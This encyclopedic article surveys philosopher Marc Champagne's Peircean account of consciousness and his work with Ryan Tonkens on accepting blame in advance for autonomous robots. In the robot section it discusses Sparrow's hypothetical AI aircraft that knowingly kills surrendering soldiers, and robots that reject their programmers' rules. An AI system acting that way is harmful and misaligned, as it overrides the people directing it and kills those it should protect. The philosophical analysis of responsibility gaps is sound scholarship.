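# Marc Champagne: philosopher of signs, consciousness and robot responsibility

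## Training, university posts and published work

Marc Champagne is a Canadian philosopher who teaches at Kwantlen Polytechnic University in British Columbia. He holds one doctorate in philosophy and another in semiotics, the study of signs and how they come to stand for things to someone. Philosophers of mind and semioticians know his account of consciousness, which builds on the work of the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce. He is also known in the ethics of machines for his work with the philosopher Ryan Tonkens on autonomous robots, which decide for themselves what to do. They proposed that a person can accept blame for such a robot's conduct in advance, much as one signs a blank check.

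Champagne's 2018 book on consciousness has had some enthusiastic reviews. In *A Watershed for Qualia*, written for readers of *The American Journal of Semiotics* who already cared about Peirce, Jamin Pelkey called the book "a triumph" and guessed that it would prove a turning point, while allowing that its time might not have come yet. Atkins (2019) gave the 127-page book a sixteen-page review, *Marc Champagne. Consciousness and the Philosophy of Signs*, in *The Journal of Mind and Behavior*.

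### Signs, qualia and the responsibility gap

John Locke introduced the word "semiotics" near the end of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the foreword to his York University dissertation, *The Semiotic Mind* (2014), Champagne explains the scope of the field with two examples from the philosopher of language H. P. Grice: spots on the skin mean measles, and three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full. Grice wanted to distinguish these two kinds of meaning. A conductor can ring three times by mistake while there are still seats, but if the patient does not have measles, the spots never meant measles. Semioticians accept the difference and ask why the word "mean" fits both cases. They answer that spots and bells are both signs, as are words and maps, and that all signs share a structure worth studying for its own sake.

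Peirce held that this structure has three parts: the thing that signifies, the object it stands for, and the interpretation someone makes of it. Signs are also linked to their objects in different ways, a word by convention, a symptom by causal contact and a map by likeness. Semioticians have long disagreed about how far signs extend. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure placed the study of signs inside social psychology, which left him with little to say about anything outside human culture. Thomas Sebeok, who did much to build up semiotics in the twentieth century, held that animals, plants and even single cells use signs. Some of his successors look for signs in matter that was never alive. In October 2008, Champagne attended the Semiotic Society of America's first session on that possibility. He thought semioticians were trying to describe nature so that human sign-use no longer looks out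 of place in it, and in 2014 he judged that they had not yet succeeded.

Peirce was a professional scientist as well as a logician. Champagne recounts in *Consciousness and the Philosophy of Signs* (2018) that Peirce began studying a logic textbook at 12 and invented a complete system of logical graphs at 57. Closer To Truth's *Champagne’s Semiotic Account*, a summary that Champagne checked in April 2026, credits Peirce with first suggesting that electrical circuits could perform logical operations. Peirce also founded pragmatism, the school that ties the meaning of an idea to its practical consequences. He held that if we cannot conceive of any practical bearing a concept's object might have, we have no reason to think the concept has an object. Champagne also credits him with introducing the term "qualia" into philosophy, which is a little surprising because many philosophers now treat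 qualia as what practical tests miss.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of a fruit. A laboratory can record many of a taste's effects on someone, such as brain activity, changes in skin moisture and verbal reports. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that no amount of such data captures what it is like to have the experience. The best-known version of this worry is Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she walks out and sees something red, which would mean that her complete physical knowledge had left something out. Others disagree, including Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, who argued in 2011 that nobody can separate the quality of an experience from the mental functions it is connected to. Champagne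 has spent much of his career on this dispute, which he approaches by asking how Peirce could have believed in both qualia and practical tests.

A newcomer also needs the term "responsibility gap", which describes a situation where a machine does harm and no human or machine can fairly be blamed for it. Suppose an armed robot picks its own targets and fires on a farmhouse with a family inside. Neither the programmers nor the officer who sent the robot out chose the farmhouse. Blaming the robot seems pointless if it cannot understand the accusation or suffer a penalty. Yet people have died, and their relatives will want someone to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens addressed the military version of the problem in "Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare", which Phenomenological Investigations' *Marc Champagne* dates to 2015.

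### Degrees and posts

Marc Champagne has a BA from Concordia University, an MA and a PhD from York University in Toronto, and a PhD from the University of Quebec in Montreal (UQAM), according to Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Dr. Marc Champagne*. He completed the UQAM doctorate first, in 2008, in a semiotics programme that the university had set up in 1979. He explains that universities award semiotics degrees mainly at the graduate level, partly because of a belief among semioticians that nobody should begin with their subject. While at UQAM he studied with the Peirce-Wittgenstein Research Group, according to his biography on The Portobello Bookshop's *Marc Champagne*.

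Champagne received his doctorate from York in July 2014. Henry Jackman advised the dissertation, and David Jopling and Jacob Beck sat on the committee. Its full title, *The Semiotic Mind: A Fundamental Theory of Consciousness*, is a response to David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind: In Search of a Fundamental Theory* (1996), a book that did more than most to persuade philosophers that ordinary science leaves experience unexplained. In the foreword, Champagne writes that semiotics is exactly the sort of theory Chalmers has been looking for. Chalmers seems to have taken this well, since Champagne thanks him in the 2018 book for his encouragement.

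Champagne then spent what he calls a "productive year of research" at the University of Helsinki. Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, who made the year possible, later became his co-author. Champagne was also an assistant professor at Trent University in Peterborough, Ontario, which the 2018 book gives as his address. By December 2019 he was listing Kwantlen as his affiliation, and by June 2022 he was chairing its philosophy department. That month he gave an online lecture for the Lyceum Institute, *Illusory signs as frustrated expectations* (2022), on what he considers Descartes' overreaction to the fact that signs can mislead us.

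The two doctorates belong to traditions that have often ignored each other. Closer To Truth traces Champagne's academic ancestry to the analytic philosophers W. V. Quine, Gilbert Ryle and David Lewis, and to the continental philosophers Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer. The analytic tradition is mostly English-speaking and works through logic and the analysis of language, while continental philosophers more often start from lived experience and history. Academic ancestry proves little about what anyone thinks, but the mixture shows in Champagne's writing. One recent chapter takes Husserl's advice to set aside our "natural attitude", the everyday habit of taking the world for granted, and applies it to smartphones.

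Champagne now has tenure at Kwantlen Polytechnic University, where he teaches philosophy and occasional courses in policy studies. The university lists seventeen courses for him, including critical thinking, introductory ethics, advanced formal logic, ancient Greek philosophy, business ethics, and free will and determinism. That range is wide even for a department with a dozen regular faculty, according to PhilPeople's count (PhilPeople is a directory of philosophers). One first-year course teaches students to think about technology by watching films.

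Champagne's PhilPeople profile mentions two roles outside the university. He is a senior fellow of the Aristotle Foundation for Public Policy, a think tank and registered charity whose founder and president is the policy analyst Mark Milke. The foundation says it wants to renew "a civil, common-sense approach" to public debate and policy in Canada. It describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no government funding. The title of its first book, *The 1867 Project: Why Canada Should Be Cherished–Not Cancelled*, suggests where it stands in Canadian arguments about the past. Champagne also founded Certified AI-Free Skills and Knowledge, a non-profit site that verifies courses in which students do all their graded work in person and offline.

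### The publications

Champagne publishes a lot, on varied subjects. PhilPeople's *Kwantlen Polytechnic University* page lists 22 items under his name from 2020 onward, two of them forthcoming.

Champagne's most useful piece on signs for a beginner is probably his annotated guide to the literature for *Oxford Bibliographies in Philosophy*, which had 80 entries when he described it in 2014. His work on the mind that led to the 2018 book began with "Explaining the Qualitative Dimension of Consciousness", which the Canadian journal *Dialogue* published in 2009, while he was between doctorates. In logic, "A Pragmatic-Semiotic Defence of Bivalence" (2021) defends the principle that every statement is either true or false. In 2020, he and Pietarinen asked whether a picture can ever be an argument, and concluded that still images cannot but moving ones might.

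Champagne's longest-running project in ethics is with Tonkens. They collaborated again on a 2023 paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics* that compares their proposal with its rivals. He also wrote about technology more broadly in "The Virtual isn't Real" (2024), whose title is its thesis. His writing on public debates tends to be shorter and more combative. "Should we be Building or Dismantling Echo Chambers?" (2025) appeared in a philosophy journal, *Contemporary Pragmatism*, but he has also written chapters for collections of critical essays on the atheist writer Sam Harris and the psychologist Mattias Desmet.

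These divisions are rough. "Needle in a needle stack", a 2025 paper, belongs under at least three of the headings because it argues that AI causes an inflation of signs, which devalues experience.

### The book on Jordan Peterson

Champagne's second book, *Myth, Meaning, and Antifragile Individualism* (2020), grew out of a hobby. He first heard of Jordan Peterson, the University of Toronto psychologist turned public intellectual, from a former student on March 16, 2017. He tried out some of his thoughts in a podcast, "Philosophizing with Champagne", whose episodes appeared on the blog Man Without Qualities. The book explains Peterson's ideas in ten chapters and assesses them in four.

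The book is sympathetic to Peterson. Champagne admires him for having a systematic view of the world and the courage to act on it, and agrees that we have to build on tradition. But he doubts Peterson's frequent claim to be doing science. He thinks the ideas that won Peterson his large following are philosophical, and that sounding familiar doesn't count against them.

Champagne's serious disagreement with Peterson is over religion. Peterson wants people to be self-reliant, but Champagne argues that religious belief hinders this, because believers are not allowed to revise it and because it preaches self-sacrifice. A later chapter, *Stone, Stone-Soup, and Soup*, develops the argument through the folk tale of a stranger who makes soup from a stone and the vegetables he persuades villagers to add. Peterson once lectured for two hours on a single line of the Bible, and in Champagne's view the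 lecture's value came from Peterson rather than from the line.

Most of the published responses to *Myth, Meaning, and Antifragile Individualism* were friendly, and they came from a fairly small circle. Nate Hochman, who reviewed the book in *The University Bookman*, found its criticisms cogent and charitable. The philosopher Stephen Hicks wrote in *Champagne’s new book on Jordan Peterson’s ideas* that he believed it was the first scholarly work on Peterson's worldview as a whole, but Hicks had also supplied the back-cover blurb. Sandra Woien of Arizona State University, who reviewed the book for the journal *Reason Papers*, later edited the collection that contains the stone-soup chapter.

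## His account of consciousness through Peirce's theory of signs

In his first book, *Consciousness and the Philosophy of Signs*, Champagne tries to show that a person can believe in qualia without giving up on science. He opens with two remarks by Peirce that seem to conflict. In a Harvard lecture of 1903, Peirce described perception and purposeful action as the two gates of thought, and said that reason requires us to reject any concept that cannot pass through both. In notes from around 1898 that he never published, he had written that each quale (the singular of "qualia") is what it is without reference to anything else. Such a quale seems unlikely to pass through the gate of action. Champagne thinks that understanding how the two remarks fit together would be progress in the philosophy of mind.

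### Feeling and doing

Nagel and Jackson both argued that an account of what an experience does would leave out what it feels like. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block named these two aspects access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. A state is access-conscious if the person can use its content in reasoning, speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. In Block's example, you are deep in conversation and suddenly notice at noon that a pneumatic drill has been going outside the window for some time. Block says that you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but access-conscious of it only from noon.

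Champagne agrees that feeling differs from doing and that both are real, but he denies that they are two separate things. To explain how this is possible, he draws on the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus. Scotus held that two features can be inseparable in existence and still differ in definition, and that this is a fact about the features rather than about our way of thinking. Theologians had worked on such distinctions to explain how God could be both one and three. Peirce admired Scotus and applied the idea to signs.

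### Considering a quality on its own

Peirce used the term "prescission" for attending to one feature apart from others with which it always occurs. In geometry, for example, we can reason about length alone, even though nobody has ever found a line without width. Prescission works in only one direction, since we can suppose a line without a solid but not a solid without lines.

The three parts of a sign are layered in the same way. For example, smoke stands for fire to a hiker. Peirce called this three-way relation Thirdness. If we leave out the hiker, smoke and fire are still causally linked, and this bare pairing is Secondness. If we leave out the fire too, we have only a grey colour and a sharp smell, related to nothing. This is Firstness, where Champagne locates qualia. He insists that we reach it only by artificial analysis, because in life every quality comes mixed with causes, memories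 and reactions.

He also restores Peirce's term "tone", which other philosophers dropped. Most philosophers know Peirce's distinction between a type, such as the English word "the", and its tokens, the twenty or so occurrences of "the" on a page. A tone is a quality considered before any question of whether or where it occurs. Frank Ramsey mentioned only types and tokens when he reviewed Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* in 1923, and the pair became standard. Champagne illustrates what the third term adds with a sentence about a man whose long fast has left him too weak to stand fast, hold fast or run fast. Someone using only types and tokens counts four tokens of one type. Champagne counts four tokens, three types (the word has three meanings here) and one tone, the look that all four share.

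We can consider the orange of a traffic cone apart from the cone. If we then treat the orange as a thing in its own right, we are doing what Peirce called hypostatic abstraction. Peirce thought this second step had its uses, but Champagne argues that in philosophy of mind it goes too far and produces a thing-like quale "that empirical evidence will seek but never find". He blames this mistake for the "hard problem", Chalmers's name for the puzzle of why brain activity comes with experience at all.

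Later in the book he makes the same point with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. These rules produce shapes that seem to glide across the grid or eat one another. Daniel Dennett uses them to explain why talk of beliefs and desires works. It picks out real patterns, so we can predict what people will do without tracking every particle. Champagne accepts this, but he disagrees with the philosopher Don Ross, who holds that reality consists of patterns at every level. Every cell in the grid has neighbours, but anyone can think about one cell and ignore the rest. Champagne believes that we arrive at the idea of qualia in this way, and that the worry about qualia will keep returning as long as people can do this.

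Champagne also thinks that patterns leave something out. Suppose one person tastes lemon, apple and lemon while another tastes avocado, banana and avocado. The two sequences have the same structure, and Champagne wants a theory of mind that distinguishes them. A functionalist, who explains mental states by what they do, would probably answer that lemons make people pucker and avocados don't, so a fuller description of the structure would show the difference. To avoid this reply, the example needs two people whose reactions match completely, which is a much stranger supposition than two people tasting different fruits.

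Atkins (2019), in *Semiotics and Phenomenality*, disputes that prescission ends in something simple. Blue has a hue, saturation and brightness, and Peirce asked an audience to compare the intensity of coloured ribbons. This counts against Champagne's remark that a prescinded quality is "clearly unstructured". It is a weaker objection to the method of prescission, since one can go on to consider hue apart from brightness.

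### Experience without a report

Block believed that access and feeling can each occur without the other, and he proposed that the brain has a separate module for phenomenal consciousness. The usual evidence for access without feeling is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but, when pressed to guess what is there, do far better than chance. Block was cautious about such cases, and Champagne is more so. The only evidence that the experience is missing is the patients' word, which psychologists don't usually take on trust. One patient described his experience as "like black on black", which Champagne points out is not nothing. Atkins finds this argument weak, because another patient said flatly that he couldn't see a thing, and the patients who give these reports have known brain damage. But Atkins has his own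 doubts about blindsight, because it is hard to project an image into a blind spot without affecting the area around it, and patients may be picking up faint cues from there.

Block took his example of feeling without access from experiments that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed rows of letters at people for a twentieth of a second. They said they had seen all the letters, but they could usually name no more than a third. He then added a sound just after the letters vanished, high for the top row, low for the bottom and in between for the middle. With the sound, people could name all or nearly all the letters in the row it indicated. Block concluded that they had experienced the whole display and lacked only the time or memory to report it.

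Champagne thinks that Block is right about the experience but that Sperling's results don't support him. Naming letters is a form of access, so the results measure only access and can't show that the experience was there before the naming. To discuss the experience before the naming, we have to suppose the naming absent, which is an act of prescission.

To make this plausible, Champagne describes a slow version of the experiment. Someone first looks at the letters for as long as she likes without doing anything about them. Then she names them, and finally she says what order she named them in. She probably read them from left to right without thinking about it. Champagne argues that if she was not conscious of the letters until she named them, then she was not conscious of naming them until she described doing so, which is absurd. He concludes that she was conscious of the letters before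 she named them.

Some of his opponents hold that a state is conscious when a second state represents it, and they usually add that the second state need not be conscious itself. They can therefore reply that the woman may be conscious of the letters, or of naming them, without being conscious of the order in which she named them.

The experiment also shows how Champagne reconciles qualia with Peirce's demand for practical effects, which need only be *conceivable*. Letters that someone could have named meet this standard, and so does a drill that someone eventually notices. Philosophers' "zombies", which think and act exactly as we do but feel nothing, fail it, because no conceivable test could tell them from us. Champagne adds that Peirce was advising people who want clear ideas, which nobody has to want all the time, and that some experiences are worth having even though they are no use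 to inquiry.

### Pointing and resembling

In 1982 Jackson held that qualia are real but cause nothing. He later gave up that view, having come to think it hard to see how anyone could talk about qualia if they had no effects. The argument against the view is that we can refer to a thing only if it has some causal influence on our referring, so we could never refer to a quality that causes nothing. Yet people who believe in such qualities take themselves to be referring to them. Champagne accepts the reasoning but rejects the claim that reference requires causal influence.

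Many philosophers respond to the story of Mary by saying that when she leaves her room she learns no new fact, and only gains a new way to point at something she already knew about. She can now say "this" and mean the experience of red. Peirce called a sign that works by pointing or causal contact an index. Champagne objects that pointing picks out a particular thing in a particular place, and Mary doesn't mean the particular thing. If "red" meant the rose in front of her, we could destroy the colour by burning the flower. She could also have pointed before her release, by putting a finger on a diagram of the right wavelength and saying "this one". An account based purely on pointing can't explain why that would have been a mistake.

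The philosopher Brian Loar tried to solve the problem by letting "this" pick out a type of sensation. Champagne replies that we only ever encounter instances of a type. For example, a person cannot tell just by looking at a painting whether anyone has copied it.

He therefore turns to icons, Peirce's name for signs that work by likeness. A lime can stand for a golf ball because of its shape, or for a blade of grass because of its colour. It can also serve as an index by marking a spot on a table. Mary's room contains nothing coloured, so nothing in it can be an icon of red. When she walks out and says "This is what red looks like", she uses all three of Peirce's kinds of sign. "Red" is a symbol, which works by convention, "this" is an index, and "looks like" appeals to an icon.

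David Papineau came close to this view by suggesting that the brain stores a template of each new kind of experience and uses it in later thoughts about that experience. Tim Crane objected that he could understand a sentence about pain in an E. M. Forster novel without hurting. Champagne grants that understanding the word needn't hurt every time, but he thinks a person who had never felt pain would not know what the word means. He also cites a 1967 study by Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer, in which people choosing the larger of two digits showed delays like those for comparing physical quantities. This suggests that even symbols still depend partly on likeness. The finding is of little help with qualia, since functionalists can easily account for quantities.

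Champagne even calls a plain blue an icon of any other blue, whether or not another exists. Atkins thinks this confuses a sign with the material it is made of. He argues that a blue swatch represents nothing until someone says, for instance, that it shows the colour of John's eyes. Atkins adds that Champagne misreports Peirce in support of the point, by writing "referential power" where Peirce was discussing the representative quality of signs in general. Champagne says elsewhere that a lone quality is only potentially a sign, which narrows the disagreement. But this also means that likeness alone cannot explain how Mary refers to red, because someone has to use the likeness.

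Champagne may not need icons to escape Jackson's argument. The argument applies to qualities that cause nothing, and the qualities Champagne describes occur only in things that have effects.

### The durian

In December 2019 Champagne gave a lecture to the Toronto Semiotic Circle in which he tried to show, without relying on science fiction, that the problem is real. He is fond of the story of Mary, but it needs awkward repairs, such as goggles to stop her seeing the colour of her own blood. It also requires her to know everything about colour vision, and no human being could know everything about any science. He instead proposed an experiment with a durian, a spiky fruit with a notorious smell.

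Champagne's durian example has three stages. In the first, you have never heard of the fruit. In the second, you know the word but have not tried the fruit, and you read about it for as long as you like. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace compared the flesh to a rich almond custard, with hints of cream cheese, onion sauce and sherry. The food writer Richard Sterling likened the smell to pig manure, turpentine, onions and a gym sock. You can also read papers on the fruit's chemistry and watch videos of people trying it for the first time. In the third stage, when you are confident that you know what durian is like, you eat one and ask yourself whether you have learned anything. Champagne expects you to say yes, and he promised his audience a tasting at the end.

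He gives two reasons why the reading falls short. First, a comparison helps only if you already know the other taste. Hearing that durian smells like asafoetida, an Indian spice, is no use if you have never smelled asafoetida. Second, you can't get a new taste by combining familiar experiences. Wasabi may be a bit like hot sauce during a sneeze, but sipping Tabasco and blowing your nose won't give you the taste of wasabi.

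The best-known way to resist such examples is the "ability hypothesis", which the philosopher Laurence Nemirow defends. On this view, Mary gains know-how when she sees red, rather than knowledge of a fact. Champagne replies that a taster might learn how to crack open a durian's shell, but that tastes and smells are not skills. This reply is too quick, because defenders of the hypothesis identify the skill with *knowing what a taste is like*, not with the taste itself. They mean the ability to imagine, remember or recognise the taste, and someone who has eaten durian can do these things much better than someone who has only read about it. Champagne's book offers him a better answer, that we recognise a taste because we have kept something that resembles it. He would still have to show that what we keep amounts to knowledge of more than how to do something.

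The other difficulty is that nobody who takes the test knows everything about durians. Champagne admits this and counts it as a virtue, since all of us are only partly informed. This makes the example easy to believe, but the tasting shows only that the reading people actually do leaves them ignorant of the taste. It cannot show that complete scientific knowledge would too, because the taster may have missed the facts that mattered. Dennett has long suspected that a Mary who really knew everything would not be surprised by red, and the durian gives him no reason to change his mind. Yet Champagne began the lecture by saying that the limits he had in mind are built into cognitive science and would not yield to more time or ingenuity, and his point about comparisons supports that claim better than the durian example does.

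He also trusts the tasters more than he trusted the blindsight patients. If most people say that eating the fruit taught them something, he thinks we should believe them. He could defend treating the two groups differently by pointing out that blindsight patients act as if they can see, whereas nothing the tasters do contradicts what they say.

### What the reviewers made of it

The reviewers were all sympathetic to Peirce but disagreed about how well Champagne explains him. Pelkey praised Champagne's examples and the care he takes with readers new to the vocabulary. Pelkey's complaints, all minor, were that Champagne lists icon, index and symbol in varying orders, cites Peirce's posthumous writings by the dates of modern editions, and writes "interpretation" where Peirce used the technical term "interpretant", meaning the further sign or effect that a sign produces.

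Vincent Colapietro, whom Champagne thanks in the book for reading the manuscript, reviewed it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He found it very suggestive and clearly written, but thought that it "comes up short" as an exposition of Peirce because Champagne needed to say much more about the threefold classifications and the categories behind them. He acknowledged that a full explanation might well have driven readers away, and counted himself among those who had failed to strike the balance. One of his complaints is partly mistaken. He was surprised not to find James Liszka or T. L. Short in the references to the opening chapters, but both are there.

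Colapietro also doubted that the book would persuade anyone who did not already share its sympathies. He predicted that people who think the hard problem has no solution will protest that Champagne finds under a rock what he put there himself. Champagne answers that colours and tastes were there all along, and look out of place only to someone who has already decided that the world is colourless. The durian example helps him here, because it doesn't require the reader to accept anything from Peirce.

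Atkins is the most critical of the three, though he calls the book a valiant effort and has no doubt that Peirce can contribute to the debate. He had been working on similar questions for about a decade, and he and Champagne had not cited each other. He reduces the book to a short argument that mental life always involves qualities, because the mind works by signs and every sign has some quality of its own.

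Nagel had called for an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experience to someone who cannot have it, and Champagne says in his introduction that Peirce's theory of signs already contains the materials for one. One of Atkins's objections is that the book never describes even the taste of a cappuccino. Champagne can hardly reply that it does, since he holds that no description could convey that taste. He explains why we have to drink the coffee to know how it tastes, which is not what Nagel wanted.

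Atkins also argues that some mental states are not signs of anything. A ringing in the ears doesn't seem to represent anything, and Champagne himself agrees with Block that parts of an orgasm don't either. Champagne's reply in the book is that representing always involves a quality, and that the quality can also occur without representing anything. But if so, being part of a working sign cannot be what makes a quality conscious.

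That leads to the most damaging objection, which is that even if every sign has a quality of its own, it does not follow that anybody feels it. Printed computer code consists of black marks on a white page, and Atkins assumes that a computer can carry out the code without feeling anything. Plants respond to light, and some semioticians say that they use signs. If a sign's quality were the same thing as feeling, plants would have feelings too.

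Champagne doesn't want to say that everything has a mind. He says that once we strip a quality of all its relations, we can no longer tell whether it belongs to the mind or to the world, so experiences are red in the same sense as apples. But a person looking at an apple feels something, while the apple does not feel its redness. Redness can't explain this difference if both the apple and the experience have it. Champagne could appeal to what the person's nervous system does with the colour, but then he would be explaining feeling by function, as his opponents do. He needs an answer, especially because he later claims that robots feel nothing.

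## How he came to robot responsibility, and his case for accepting blame in advance

Champagne was working on robots by 2012, two years before he received his York doctorate. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) thank the participants at a 2012 joint meeting of two societies, one for computing and philosophy and one for artificial intelligence, where they had presumably presented the idea. *Philosophy & Technology* received the paper in January 2013 and published it online that October. It appeared in print in 2015, the date other philosophers usually give.

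Tonkens was then at Monash University's Centre for Human Bioethics in Melbourne and had published his own paper on virtuous machines in 2012. He later moved to Lakehead University in Ontario, where he works in philosophy and health care ethics.

Champagne and Tonkens do not explain in the paper what drew them to robots. They wrote it because they thought the philosopher Robert Sparrow had gone too quickly from a real problem to a ban on autonomous weapons. The comparison with informed consent in medical research sounds like Tonkens's contribution, and the comparison with the meaning of a word sounds like Champagne's, but this is only inference.

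### A link made by agreement

The word "chair" stands for chairs only because people agree that it does. Champagne and Tonkens call this kind of link imputed, and say that such links are "made, not found". (Peirce had used "imputed" in the same way when he defined symbols in 1867, though they don't cite him.) They argue that responsibility can also be imputed. We usually blame people for what they caused, but a person might also become responsible for a robot's acts by agreeing to it.

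They admit that scapegoating works in the same way, since a crowd can blame anyone for a crime. They think consent distinguishes someone we can fairly blame from a scapegoat. The comparison with words shows that people can create links by agreement, but it can't show that consent makes blame fair, because agreeing on what a word means doesn't get anyone punished. Consent alone therefore has to justify the blame, and the main objections concern whether it can.

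### Sparrow's dilemma

In 2007 Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The AI knows they are surrendering and decides to kill them anyway, without mistaking them for someone else or misunderstanding its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an AI does it.

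Sparrow argues that blaming the robot would be irrational, because it can't suffer, and that blaming the programmers or the officer who sent it would be unfair, because none of them decided to kill the soldiers. Since the ethics of war requires someone to answer for an atrocity, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

The dilemma depends on how autonomous Sparrow's robot is. It acts for its own reasons, learns from experience, and can reject its programmers' rules. Champagne and Tonkens point out that no existing military robot is like this. They also reject solutions that make the robot less free. One group of researchers had proposed giving military robots a "slave morality", and Champagne and Tonkens reply that this is like solving the problem of serial killers by wishing they were kittens. Others had suggested reprogramming a robot after it commits an atrocity. That might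 prevent another atrocity, but it would not hold anyone responsible for the one already committed.

### Who signs, and what they risk

Champagne and Tonkens accept that we can't fairly blame the robot or its programmers. They propose that before an army deploys autonomous robots, a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, should agree to take the blame for whatever the robots do. She signs knowing that the robots will make their own decisions, which she can't predict. If they kill prisoners, she may lose her office, pay a fine or go to prison. She also gets the praise if they behave admirably, though the two philosophers concede that this is less intuitive. They see the risk as part of holding a powerful position.

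She has to sign freely. If someone forces her to, the responsibility passes to whoever forced her. Lower-ranking soldiers can also record whether they accept a share of the responsibility. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept such terms, and think the answers might be enough to stop the development of these weapons.

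They state that they do not endorse the use of such weapons. They claim only that if an army deploys autonomous robots, someone can and should accept responsibility beforehand. They summarise Sparrow's advice as a warning not to push the button because it might lead to senseless violence, to which they add that "if it does, you will be held responsible and punished".

Champagne and Tonkens respond to the cynical objection that after each atrocity the army would punish one signatory and find another. They argue that volunteers should become scarcer as people see what happened to the last signatory. They add that anyone cynical enough to expect repeated massacres should also doubt that armies would obey a ban.

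They also claim that the idea is familiar. A ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do, even when nobody can trace their actions to her, and the Nuremberg trials held commanders partly responsible for their troops. These precedents are weaker than they look. A captain can train, supervise and discipline her officers, and international law generally holds commanders liable for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Someone who signs for a fully autonomous robot has no comparable control over it.

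### From armies to all robots

Ten years later, Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extended the proposal to robots of every kind. They begin with Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car struck and killed in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors charged the woman behind the wheel, who had been streaming a television show. Champagne and Tonkens ask whom we would blame if nobody were behind the wheel and the car made its own decisions.

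They then describe two versions of a nightmare. In the first, a robot that you had nothing to do with kills several people, and a mob blames you. In the second, you calmed a nervous public by promising to answer for anything the robot did, and then switched it on yourself. The mob blames you again, but this time the blame seems justified.

They use this contrast to classify the ways to deal with harm caused by an autonomous robot. They ask whether a person volunteers to answer for the harm or is forced to, and whether this happens before or after the harm. These two questions give four options, and the fifth is to pretend that the robot is to blame.

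| Option | Who makes the person answerable? | When? | Champagne and Tonkens's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check | She does | Before any harm | Just, because she agreed while she could still refuse |
| Martyrdom | She does | After the harm | Unjust to accept, and too late to prevent anything |
| Scapegoating | Other people | After the harm | Unjust, because she had nothing to do with it |
| Framing | Other people | Before any harm | Unjust, because they chose her arbitrarily |
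| Pretence | Nobody; people act as if the robot were to blame | No set time | Mock justice, because the robot feels nothing |

Signing makes a person answerable for the robot, but the person is not to blame unless the robot hurts someone. The promise also has to be public. Champagne and Tonkens say that a person alone in a basement cannot vouch for a robot, just as two people cannot marry without the witnesses and documents their society requires. This fits the comparison with words, which also need a community to give them meaning.

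The 2023 paper puts more weight on deterrence. A person who might go to prison for what a robot does will want to train it for longer and test it more carefully before she switches it on. Martyrs and scapegoats take the blame only after the harm is done, too late to encourage that care. People might, however, become so cautious that they leave life-saving machines in storage. Champagne and Tonkens reply that less autonomous robots could probably provide most or all of the same benefits. That seems right, but it also suggests that there will seldom be a good reason to accept blame in advance for whatever a more autonomous robot does.

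### Blame without fault

In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener raised the most serious objection to the proposal. Suppose a commander signs, and the robot kills civilians. If she was at fault in sending it, we can blame her for that, and her signature adds nothing. If she was not at fault, blame is inappropriate whatever she signed, because declaring that you deserve hatred doesn't make you deserve it.

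Champagne and Tonkens reply that indirect fault is enough when a person has agreed to accept it, especially if no other kind is available. The robot would have done nothing if she had not vouched for it. She could not have known that it *would* cause harm, but they think blame is appropriate because she should have known that it *could*.

Kiener's argument still applies to this reply. Taking a risk is not always a fault, even when things go badly. A commander might have had excellent reasons to use the robot and taken every precaution. Kiener compares such a person to a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. If the commander had no good reason to take the risk, she was reckless, and we can blame her for that even if she never signed anything accepting blame in advance.

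Champagne and Tonkens consider a similar case. A parent hires a neighbour as a babysitter because the neighbour promised to be good, and the neighbour kills the child. Nobody tries the parent for murder. They say this is because the neighbour is there to be punished, whereas a robot would not care about being punished. But suppose the neighbour dies before the trial. We would still not try the parent for murder, so a person can't deserve punishment just because there is nobody else to punish.

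Kiener also objected that the proposal gives the signatory either too little choice or too much. If her job requires her to sign, she accepts unlimited liability for things she can't foresee. If she can refuse, there may be nobody to blame. Champagne and Tonkens have a good answer to the second problem. Under their proposal, nobody may switch the robot on until someone has signed, so if nobody signs, the robot does no harm.

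Kiener suggests that people can make themselves answerable after the harm as well as before it. Champagne and Tonkens compare such volunteers to a Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur, an offer a decent community would turn down. The comparison is unfair to Kiener, who restricts the power to people involved in developing or using the system and is not talking about punishment. By answerability he means a duty to explain what happened, which can lead to further duties, such as apologising and looking after the victims. An engineer who offers to do this after an accident is behaving well, and it is hard to see why anyone should refuse her. Although her offer won't deter anyone, a victim may care more about getting an explanation than about deterrence.

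Kiener has since moved further from Champagne and Tonkens. In 2022 he assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, but in the 2025 article *AI and Responsibility* he argues that AI instead leaves us with an abundance of responsibility.

### Responsibility in name only

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who write on the ethics of autonomous weapons, objected in 2022 that the proposal makes people responsible in name only, because it picks them out by rank. They also listed conditions that a person must meet before we can hold her morally responsible. One of these, the causality condition, requires her decision or action to be causally connected to the harm.

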